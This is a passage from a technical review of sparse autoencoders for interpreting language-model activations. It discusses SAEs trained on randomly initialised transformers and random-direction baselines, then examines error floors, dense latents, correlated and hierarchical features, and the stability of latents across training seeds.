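One could build a second surrogate, following Eichhorn and colleagues, by shuffling each ICA component separately across tokens and rotating the result to random axes. If random directions in the real data have heavier tails than in the shuffled data, the components tend to be large on the same tokens. This comparison should skip the length normalisation, which would hide part of the effect.

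If many directions have heavier tails than the spherical surrogate, a common scale factor cannot explain them, but the features still need not be sparse. For example, each direction could have its own scale factor, equal to 5 in a tenth of contexts and 1 in the rest, with different directions scaled up in different contexts. Every such direction would have a kurtosis of about 16.5 before normalisation, and the test would correctly identify it as special. Yet its values would almost never be zero, and they would still vary in most contexts, though less widely.

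## Sparse autoencoders on random networks and Gaussian data

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) works only because a network has learned sparse features, it should fail on a network that has learned nothing. One group of researchers tested this by training SAEs on language models with random weights. Another group used a trained language model but fixed parts of the SAE at random values. Several standard measures of success stayed high in both cases, for different reasons.

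### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five variants of each model:

| Variant | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | random | trained |
| Re-randomised throughout | random | random, but fixed for each token |
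| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Control | trained | new Gaussian noise at every position |

Heap and colleagues made the re-randomised variants by replacing each trained weight matrix with Gaussian weights of the same mean and variance. The control has trained weights, but its input is meaningless because a token's embedding, the vector with which it enters the network, is different every time the token occurs.

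Heap and colleagues used TopK SAEs with k = 32 and 64 latents per coordinate, and trained them on 100 million tokens. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe what activates each one. They then gave the same model passages with some tokens marked, and it predicted from the description alone whether the latent was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that a correct marking ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

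The three randomised variants scored much closer to the trained models than to the control. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 16 latents from the trained version scored between 0.63 and 0.99, averaging 0.85, while five early-layer latents from its control scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The control also often had far lower explained variance than the other four variants, and its reconstruction errors tended to grow with depth while theirs shrank.

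These results held for larger and smaller dictionaries and for ten times as much training data. One of these checks also raises doubts about the explanation score, because it shows that the score measures how easy the sampled latents are to describe and is almost unrelated to how well the code fits the activations. On the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with only two latents per coordinate and k = 4 reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE did, but its latents scored about as well.

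### A latent for every token

An untrained language model has sparse features because its input is sparse. Each position in a text holds one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Before the first layer, the activation vector is therefore a weighted sum of token embeddings with a single non-zero coefficient, even if the embeddings are random. The token can still be partly recovered from later activations, because later layers only add to this vector. The SAE for the largest model has 262,144 latents, or about five per vocabulary item.

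These features also produce heavy tails. Suppose the embeddings are random vectors of equal length in 4,096 dimensions, and a token fills one in a thousand positions. Even without training, the values along that token's direction have a kurtosis of about 650. Most of the extremely heavy-tailed components that Liu and Han found in trained models also responded to a particular word or symbol, so an untrained model might well have produced similar ones.

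Heap and colleagues' examples fit this account. The paper shows nine randomly chosen latents from the randomised versions of the largest model, and each is active on a single vocabulary item in its strongest examples, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". One responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, so a simple latent can still get a poor description.

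To measure this, they added up each latent's activation on every vocabulary item over its strongest examples. If p_v is the share that falls on item v, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

Entropy is zero when all the activation falls on one item and grows as the activation spreads over more items. It was low at every depth in the randomised models, consistently high in the control, and rose with depth in the trained models.

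Entropy alone does not identify learned features, since noise also produces high entropy. Heap and colleagues found latents with both high entropy and a good explanation score only in trained models. For example, a latent in layer 20 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to parts of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie. Its entropy is 0.64, slightly above the control's typical values, but its explanation score is 0.90. In the randomised models, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse explanations.

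The measure can also miss learned features. A latent that responds to "Development" only in discussions of economics depends on context, but its entropy would be zero, the same as that of a latent that responds to the word everywhere.

Replies to the paper focused on the same weakness. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that the scores were similar because a latent tied to one token is the easiest kind to explain. The commenter also described a latent that tracks position in the text and doubted that an SAE on a random transformer would find one. A second commenter bet that good SAE features from random networks would be "qualitatively much worse" than those from real ones, and blamed the evaluation methods.

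Heap and colleagues narrowed their claims in later versions of their paper. The abstract of the first version, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, reported that SAE latents were similarly interpretable in random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. The version listed for ICLR 2026, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports similar scores "in many settings" and concludes that high average scores are not enough by themselves. The criticism has moved from SAEs to how researchers score them, which fits the entropy results better.

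### Sparsity inherited from text or created by the network

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations for their results. The input may already be a sparse code that random layers largely preserve, or random layers may make activations easier to code sparsely. They explore both with small artificial examples but leave open which matters more in transformers.

The example for preservation starts with coefficients z drawn from a Lomax distribution, a power law on the positive numbers. With the paper's parameters, the probability that a coefficient exceeds t is 1/(1 + t), so half the coefficients are below 1 and one in a hundred is above 99. The paper calls these coefficients sparse, which is reasonable for a power law with a tail index of 1, although none is exactly zero.

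The activation vector is x = Dz + noise, as before. Multiplying it by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The matrix changes the feature directions but not the coefficients z, so a sparse code stays sparse. However, it preserves any z, including one with Laplace-distributed coefficients, which is not sparse. Recovery can also become harder, because a random square matrix increases the typical overlap between random feature directions by about 40 per cent.

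To see whether a nonlinear network has a similar effect, Heap and colleagues projected three Lomax features into two dimensions and passed 10,000 points through a random two-layer network with ReLU units. The input points lay mostly along three arms, one for each feature, because one coefficient was usually much larger than the others. The output still had arms, but fewer points fell between them than in the input.

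In a larger experiment, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on two artificial datasets and on the outputs of a random two-layer network for each. One dataset was sparse, generated in the same way as in Conjecture's 2022 recovery test, and the other was Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation. At a given explained variance, the SAEs found much sparser codes for the sparse data than for the Gaussian data. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs. The random network made even the Gaussian data easier to code sparsely, so an SAE can find a fairly sparse code even when the input isn't sparse and the network is untrained.

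Some of this effect may have little to do with features. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so its average output is positive. For Gaussian input centred on zero and a network without biases, about 32 per cent of the output's squared length is a constant offset, which a single always-active latent could reproduce. Some of the effect may also come from the sparsity measure in the main comparison, which is the sum of absolute coefficients divided by the square root of their Euclidean length. As written, this measure falls when all the coefficients shrink, even if the same number are active, so a network that merely shrinks its input would seem to make it sparser. Heap and colleagues also plotted the number of active latents, which does not have this problem.

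They repeated the comparison with GloVe vectors, a standard set of pretrained word vectors. The gap between these and their Gaussian control was smaller than for the artificial sparse data. As before, passing either set through a random network made it easier to code. Word vectors therefore seem to have some sparse structure beyond their mean and variance, but much less than the artificial data. This result supports inherited sparsity less strongly than the one-token-per-position argument, which does not require the embeddings themselves to be sparse. The GloVe comparison includes each word's vector once, whereas an SAE on a language model receives the same token vectors repeatedly.

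The control in the transformer experiment also supports inheritance. Its input was noise, and explanations of its latents were at chance level. If the architecture alone created interpretable latents, they should have appeared there too. The control's reconstruction errors also tended to increase through the layers, although Heap and colleagues had expected Gaussian input to become less Gaussian and easier to reconstruct. However, the control has trained weights. Heap and colleagues did not test random weights with new noise at every position, which would show more directly what a random transformer does to input without consistent tokens.

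### Tests that separate trained from random networks

Bricken and colleagues had already included a random-weights comparison in their 2023 study of a one-layer transformer. According to the passage quoted in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, many latents from the random network responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find convincing interpretations for them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. Heap and colleagues found similar kinds of latents in random networks, and the studies differ mainly in that Bricken and colleagues judged the latents not tied to one token by hand, while Heap and colleagues used an average score.

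Chess models allow a more objective test because the researcher knows the position on the board. In 2024, Karvonen and co-authors found that SAEs captured the state of the board better in trained game-playing models than in random ones. Whether a knight is on f3 depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a latent that only identifies the latest move is not enough to determine it. Ordinary text rarely comes with such a list of facts that the network must have worked out, so researchers rely on descriptions and average scores.

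### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and restricted the SAE instead. They used three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the directions that determine when latents activate stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
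- Soft-frozen decoder: each dictionary direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. All are BatchTopK SAEs, which let the number of active latents vary between tokens. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma with an average of 160 active latents. Probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering other facts about it.

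| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE had an average explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. In the SAE with a frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of latents still scored above 0.7.

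Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. Their headline figures for probing and editing come from different baselines, and no single baseline comes close on every measure. Across both models and two SAE types, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and it did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The gaps are often small, however, and the benchmark may be partly why. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the suite that supplies these tests and found two of its other measures too unreliable to use and the rest noisier than researchers had assumed.

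The soft-frozen baseline is also much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the SAE can learn a great deal about a feature while staying within the 0.8 limit. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature, but a latent can be useful without being that close. Their result shows that SAEs can score well on the benchmarks with imprecise directions, but it is weak evidence that SAEs learn no features.

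### How well random directions fit anything

The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test of what a sparse fit means, because one can calculate how well random directions should do. Take any vector in M dimensions and N random directions of length 1. The readouts along these directions are roughly Gaussian, with a variance of 1/M times the vector's squared length. Keep the k directions with the largest readouts, weight each by its readout, add them up and rescale the sum. If q is the average squared readout of the chosen directions, measured in units of that variance, the reconstruction explains a share

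s / (1 + s), with s = kq/M

of the squared length. For Gemma, k = 160 and N = 73,728, so the chosen directions are the top 0.2 per cent and q is about 10. This gives s ≈ 0.69 and a share of about 41 per cent. The argument assumes nothing about the vector, so it applies equally to language-model activations and to Gaussian noise.

| Activations | Predicted for random directions | Measured with frozen random directions | Fully trained |
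|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Gemma, layer 19 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Llama, layer 16 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

The measured figures come from Korznikov and colleagues, for BatchTopK SAEs with uniformly random dictionary directions. The 0.57 in the earlier table is for random directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations. An SAE with uniformly random directions would thus explain around 0.4 of the variance in data with no sparse structure, and matching the covariance raises this further without any learned features. Full training adds a lot more, but a fully trained SAE might also exceed 0.57 on Gaussian data with Gemma's covariance, so the gain from training cannot all be counted as evidence of sparse features.

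The same calculation changes how to interpret Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on artificial data. They generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. For the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Random directions alone should explain about 62 per cent of the variance here, so the 67 per cent that Korznikov and colleagues describe as reasonably strong reconstruction is only slightly above the baseline. Comparing the two figures would have suggested that the SAEs had not recovered the features.

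This problem was also hard, because the compressed sensing estimate of the number of coordinates needed, k ln(N/k), is about 102, slightly more than the 100 available. In the 2022 recovery test, the estimate was far below the number available. A TopK SAE still recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. The individual coefficients have a kurtosis of roughly 200, but mixing reduces the excess kurtosis to about 0.4 along a feature's own direction and 0.2 along a random one. An SAE can therefore find sparse features in activations that look almost perfectly Gaussian, although a failed SAE may look nearly as good as the random baseline.

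When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common ones. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive. On a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. It explained 95 per cent of the variance there, but its average similarity to the true directions was at most 0.83.

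### Which inferences survive

A sparse fit is evidence of non-Gaussian structure if an SAE fits the activations clearly better than an equally large and fully trained SAE fits Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. Explained variance alone is not enough, because it depends heavily on dictionary size and the number of active latents. Even a clearly better fit does not show where the structure came from. It could come from the text itself, which consists of discrete, mostly rare tokens.

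To attribute a sparse code to training, researchers also need to compare the trained network with a random one given the same text. The best evidence would be latents that have no counterpart in the random network and that respond either consistently across many different tokens or to the same token only in certain contexts. The surname latent and the chess results are evidence of this kind, so the similar average scores do not show that trained networks contain nothing more than random ones.

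A latent can describe the input accurately without affecting the output, so showing that the network uses a feature requires further evidence. Editing experiments test this more directly than reconstruction or explanation scores do. But the frozen baselines show that an edit can succeed even when the latents' directions are imprecise or random, especially when the experimenter trains a mask to choose which latents to change. A successful edit therefore shows that the chosen latents together carry usable information, but not that any one of them is a unit of the network's own computation.

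## How well sparse codes fit the activations of trained networks

The sparse linear model behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assumes that only a few coefficients are active on each token, that features occur independently, and that a simple encoder can detect each feature. If a single correct dictionary exists, separate training runs should also find it. Trained networks violate all of these assumptions to some degree, but most of the violations are compatible with sparse features.

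### The error that remains as dictionaries grow

If every activation vector were a sum of at most k features, a large enough SAE with k active latents should reconstruct it almost perfectly. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their reconstruction error:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here n is the number of latents, and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average vector. The first term shrinks as n grows, while the second does not depend on n. The table gives values calculated from the formula, assuming natural logarithms.

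| Latents | Error with k = 32 | Error with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

According to the fit, an SAE would leave nearly a fifth of the variance unexplained however many latents it had. This is not easily explained by a limit on how many latents can be active at once. If each token had 200 equally strong features, raising the number of active latents (k) from 32 to 128 would cut the unavoidable error from 84 to 36 per cent, but the minimum error estimated by the fit falls only from 20 to 18 per cent.

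Gao and colleagues had not been sure there would be a floor. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. Noise would look like a floor because extra latents barely reduce the error in reconstructing it. For pure Gaussian noise in d dimensions, doubling the number of latents multiplies the best achievable error by about 2^(−2k/d). With k = 32 and d = 4,096, doubling reduces the error by about 1 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the first term of the formula.

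The floor is extrapolated and cannot hold for dictionaries of every size. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active latent if it had a latent for each possible vector. We could learn nothing about features from such a dictionary.

The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct also affects the network's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of the computation. The same SAE scores 98.2 per cent on a more common measure, which compares the damage to predictions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The error floor is evidence against sparse features accounting for everything in the activations, but it is compatible with a large sparse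 part.

### Structure in the remainder

Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied what SAEs leave out, which they call dark matter, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They used 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For each SAE, they used 150,000 tokens to fit a linear map from the activation vector to the SAE's error vector, then tested the map on another 97,000 tokens. The maps predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance. A similar fit usually predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's squared length. Large and small SAEs performed poorly on mostly the same tokens.

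Some of this predictability is automatic. If an SAE scales its reconstructions to minimise squared error, multiplying x by a constant predicts a share of the error vector equal to the share of variance the SAE leaves unexplained. An SAE that misses 20 per cent of the variance would therefore have an error that is at least 20 per cent linearly predictable, even on Gaussian data. Engels and colleagues' maps do more than rescale x, since their predictions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x.

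They then split the error into a part that the linear map predicts and a nonlinear part. The linear part shrank as SAEs grew, which suggests that it includes features the smaller SAEs had not learned. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant when the number of active latents was fixed. New SAEs trained on each part explained 46 per cent of the variance of the linear part and 41 per cent of the variance of the nonlinear part, and the latents for the nonlinear part were slightly harder to interpret. Both parts matter to the model's predictions, since restoring either one improved them roughly in proportion to its size.

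Some of the unexplained variance could come from the encoder, which computes every latent in a single pass. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with an iterative search that used the same number of active latents. The unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 per cent, and its nonlinear part barely changed. A better encoder therefore does little to improve the fit of these dictionaries, although training the encoder and dictionary together might produce a better dictionary.

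Another argument in defence of sparse coding comes from the length of x. If x is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, its squared length is close to the sum of the squared coefficients. If each feature is either absent or present at a typical strength, its squared coefficient is proportional to its coefficient, so a linear function of x should predict the squared length well. Engels and colleagues found that it does so almost perfectly, which they call reassuring for the view that activations are sums of linear features.

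Dense data can also pass this test. Suppose x is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and its mean is γ times as long as the typical deviation from the mean. A linear function of x then predicts 2γ²/(2γ² + 1) of the variance of its squared length, or about 95 per cent when γ is 3. Language-model activations often have a large constant offset, so the test would be more informative on centred activations.

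### Latents that are active on many tokens

SAEs often contain some latents that are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens, even though the training objective favours sparsity. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training creates these dense latents or they reflect something in the activations. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents formed as before. This shows that the formation of dense latents depends on the activations and not on training alone.

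Most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Because a latent can't be negative, an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. Sun and colleagues identified several uses for such quantities:

- Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or context.
- Some promote output tokens that begin with a particular letter.
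- Some help to control how confident the model's predictions are.
- Some seem to mark the current topic, whatever it is.

The meaning of the topic latents appears to change with the context. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along these directions, and another language model judged which of the pair's two meanings the resulting text matched. For the 11 pairs they list, the judge found the result unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when it saw examples from the same context, but in 53 to 80 per cent when it saw examples from other contexts. This counts against giving each latent one fixed description, which is a separate question from whether the latent is sparse.

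Dense latents make up a larger share of each code than of the dictionary. Based on Sun and colleagues' percentages, about 0.75 per cent of the latents in the layer-25 SAE are dense. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, that is about 120, of which at least 12 would be active on an average token.

These results show that some of the model's real features are not sparse, so a complete description must include a dense part. Searching for features by their heavy tails can miss such features. For example, if all positions in a text are equally common, a signal proportional to position has a kurtosis of 1.8, well below a Gaussian's 3, so a search for high kurtosis would miss it even though the network depends on it.

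### Correlated and hierarchical features

An SAE's sparsity setting matters more when features are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with artificial data containing 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. About 11 features were active at a time, and some tended to occur together while others tended not to. An SAE with an average of 11 active latents learned the true features exactly. An SAE with 18 learned many correct latents but also some that mixed features. In an SAE with 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features.

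Mixing lowers the error when latents are scarce. Suppose feature B is active 60 per cent of the time that feature A is, always with strength 1, and the SAE has no spare latent for B. Adding 0.6 of B's direction to A's latent reduces the expected squared error due to B from 0.6 to 0.24. In the 50-feature example, the SAE with 5 active latents had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true feature directions and the same number of active latents. The SAE with the wrong directions would therefore look better on a plot of error against sparsity, which is the usual way to compare SAEs.

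Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when too few latents are active, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so gradient descent will not settle on it. An SAE that started with 20 active latents and gradually moved to 11 found the correct features, but one that started with 2 did not fully recover.

With the right number of active latents, the SAE recovered correlated features perfectly, so this result is not evidence against sparse coding. But nobody knows the right number for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the number that minimizes the average overlap between dictionary directions. This method gave the correct number in their artificial data, and on Gemma 2 2B it matched the setting at which individual latents best predicted known concepts. They conclude that most SAEs in common use are too sparse.

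Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, choose the number of active latents separately for each input. If the dictionary directions are nearly perpendicular, the code and the activation vector should have about the same norm. Their encoder therefore adds latents until the two norms match, and it reconstructs activations about as well as a tuned TopK SAE. They also found that public SAE dictionaries often contain directions that overlap more than the theory allows. Their measure depends only on the most similar pair, so a few near-duplicates are enough to produce this result.

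Hierarchies, such as "bird" under "animal", are a more demanding form of dependence. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tests SAEs on 20 artificial concepts arranged as 11 parents, 3 of which have 3 children each. Parent and child directions are perpendicular, but sibling directions may overlap. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged the children's directions with their parents'. A Matryoshka SAE, which is designed to encourage hierarchies, kept parents and children apart but distorted the relations between siblings.

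The alternative, MP-SAE, uses an older algorithm called matching pursuit as its encoder. The encoder finds the dictionary direction that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the process with the remainder. For example, after subtracting the contribution of "animal", it may find "bird". MP-SAE recovered both kinds of relation as long as siblings did not overlap too strongly. On four vision models, it also reconstructed activations better than the other SAEs with the same number of active latents.

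MP-SAE keeps both the equation x = Dz and the sparsity of z, so its success is evidence against single-pass encoders, not against either assumption. *From Flat to Hierarchical* treats MP-SAE's better reconstruction as indirect evidence that it captures some of the dark matter. That evidence is weak, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example shows that better reconstruction can come from worse features. The results on the artificial hierarchy are better evidence because the true directions are known.

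### Dependence between tokens

Features also persist from one token to the next, whereas an SAE's loss treats tokens as independent. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected each activation vector from two language models onto the space spanned by earlier vectors from the same text. With 500 earlier tokens, the projection captured up to 80 per cent of the variance.

Chance accounts for part of that figure, since 500 random vectors in a 2,304-dimensional space would capture about 22 per cent. The projection also uses the current vector to set the weights on the earlier ones, so it measures how much the vectors share rather than how well the earlier ones predict the current one. But the activations were much more structured over time than an artificial signal whose statistics were the same at every position.

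Lubana and colleagues also estimated the number of dimensions along which activations vary at each position in a text. This number rose steadily with position but stayed nearly constant for the artificial signal. If later tokens carry more active features, no single number of active latents is right for a whole text. An SAE with too few active latents to capture the local structure must switch between sets of latents as the activation vector moves smoothly, so two very similar vectors can have quite different codes.

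Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation vector into two perpendicular parts. An attention mechanism constructs the first part from earlier tokens, and a sparse code describes the second, which contains the new information. Lubana and colleagues report that the first part follows slow changes, such as the boundaries between events in a story, which ordinary SAEs handle poorly.

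These results are evidence against independence across tokens and a fixed level of sparsity, but they are compatible with sparse coding of the new information at each token. A defender can add that an SAE that assumes independence can still find dependent features. If every token in a French passage contains a strong French feature, an ordinary SAE can activate its French latent on all of them. The assumption is most harmful when a feature is weak or ambiguous, because the SAE cannot use neighbouring tokens as evidence of whether the feature is present.

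### What each encoder assumes about concepts

An encoder also restricts the shape of the region in which a latent can be active. Hindupur and colleagues derive these shapes by treating the encoder's last step as a projection. The encoder computes a list of readouts v, then outputs the closest list to v that satisfies certain rules. ReLU requires only that no entry be negative, while TopK also requires that at most k entries be non-zero.

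A ReLU latent is active wherever w·x + b is positive, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a JumpReLU latent is also active on one side of a flat boundary. Either can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from all the others. For example, if three concepts lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction, a ReLU latent can respond to the third alone or to the second and third, but not to the second alone. A TopK latent is active wherever its readout is among the k largest, so it separates concepts mainly by their angle. TopK also assigns the same number of latents to every concept, however many dimensions the concept occupies.

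Hindupur and colleagues designed another encoder, SpaDE, around distances. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a point in activation space, and the code is

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Sparsemax maps a list of numbers to the closest list whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. This usually sets the entries for distant prototypes to exactly zero, and the number of non-zero entries can vary from input to input.

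One experiment compared the encoders on artificial two-dimensional clusters, each standing for a concept. It scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent responds to every point in a cluster and to nothing else. On a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, the best ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE latents all scored 1. On a cluster closer to the origin, which no straight line could separate, no ReLU or JumpReLU latent scored above 0.5, while SpaDE's best latent still scored 1.

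In another experiment, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other encoders used more latents for the more complex clusters.

In an experiment in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), ReLU latents responded to the inseparable cluster, though they also responded to other clusters. The paper's claim that a latent will never activate for a concept that does not fit its encoder is therefore too strong.

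The experiments also define a concept differently from the sparse linear model. Each point belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas the linear model assumes that an activation vector can contain several features at once. In the linear model, clusters at different distances along one direction would be one feature at different strengths, and a ReLU latent would represent it correctly. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. They also tested the encoders on a vision model, where SpaDE's latents matched some image classes perfectly, but image classes are mutually exclusive too. The results show that the choice of encoder affects which concepts an SAE can isolate, but they are not an argument against sparsity, because SpaDE's own codes are sparse.

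### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in the seed. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on activations from one MLP block of Pythia 160M, computed on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

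They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42 per cent of latents were shared, compared with 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

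The shared latents reflect the data, because similarities this high would practically never occur by chance in hundreds of dimensions. But many of the unshared latents also had good descriptions, so a single SAE misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the network's features.

The overlap between SAEs trained from different seeds depends a good deal on their design and training. It fell with more latents and more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent of latents in common. SAEs can also disagree when the data really are sparse. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, some SAEs recovered almost none of the true features, so there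 would have been little reason to expect two seeds to give similar latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text.

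Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents often reflect a low-dimensional subspace that does reappear. For example, a network may represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Many sets of directions in the circle's plane describe it equally well, so two SAEs can recover the same plane but learn different latents. This counts against the assumption that every feature is a single direction, but not necessarily against sparsity, because the plane may be active on only a few tokens.

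Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, increased the agreement between seeds by penalising large weights. On Pythia 70M, the share of live latents common to three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. At k = 40, however, the penalty also reduced the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 590, and most of the percentage increase came from removing latents that were not shared. They suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn similar features, but did not test this.

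Researchers also need to measure agreement between seeds directly, because SAEs can perform alike without learning the same latents. The full title of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes the statement that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

### A comparison that would settle the matter

Most of the evidence above comes from comparing one SAE with another. Testing whether activations are sparse requires comparing sparse models with non-sparse ones. Reconstruction error is a poor basis for that comparison, since a larger dictionary lowers it whether or not the activations are sparse.

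A fairer score is the probability that each model assigns to held-out activation vectors or, equivalently, their description length at a fixed accuracy. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses description length to compare ordinary SAEs with a version for vision models that activates directions in blocks. Larger blocks reduce the reconstruction error but require more numbers to describe each active block. Blocks of 2 to 4 dimensions gave the shortest description, which is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' evidence that some features are planes or other small subspaces.

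To test sparsity itself, the comparison would need at least three models, each fitted to the same activations:

- a dense model, consisting of a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix;
- a scale mixture based on such a Gaussian;
- a sparse model, with an overcomplete dictionary, mostly zero coefficients and a Gaussian remainder.

The dense model's score has an exact formula:

−log p(x) = ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + ½ log det(2πΣ)

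where μ is the average vector and Σ the covariance matrix. The scale mixture requires only an additional average over possible lengths. The sparse model is harder to score because many codes can produce the same vector. In practice, researchers would choose one good code and add the cost of sending it to the cost of sending the remainder. This can only make the sparse model look worse than it is, so a win for it would be convincing, while a loss might be the encoder's fault.

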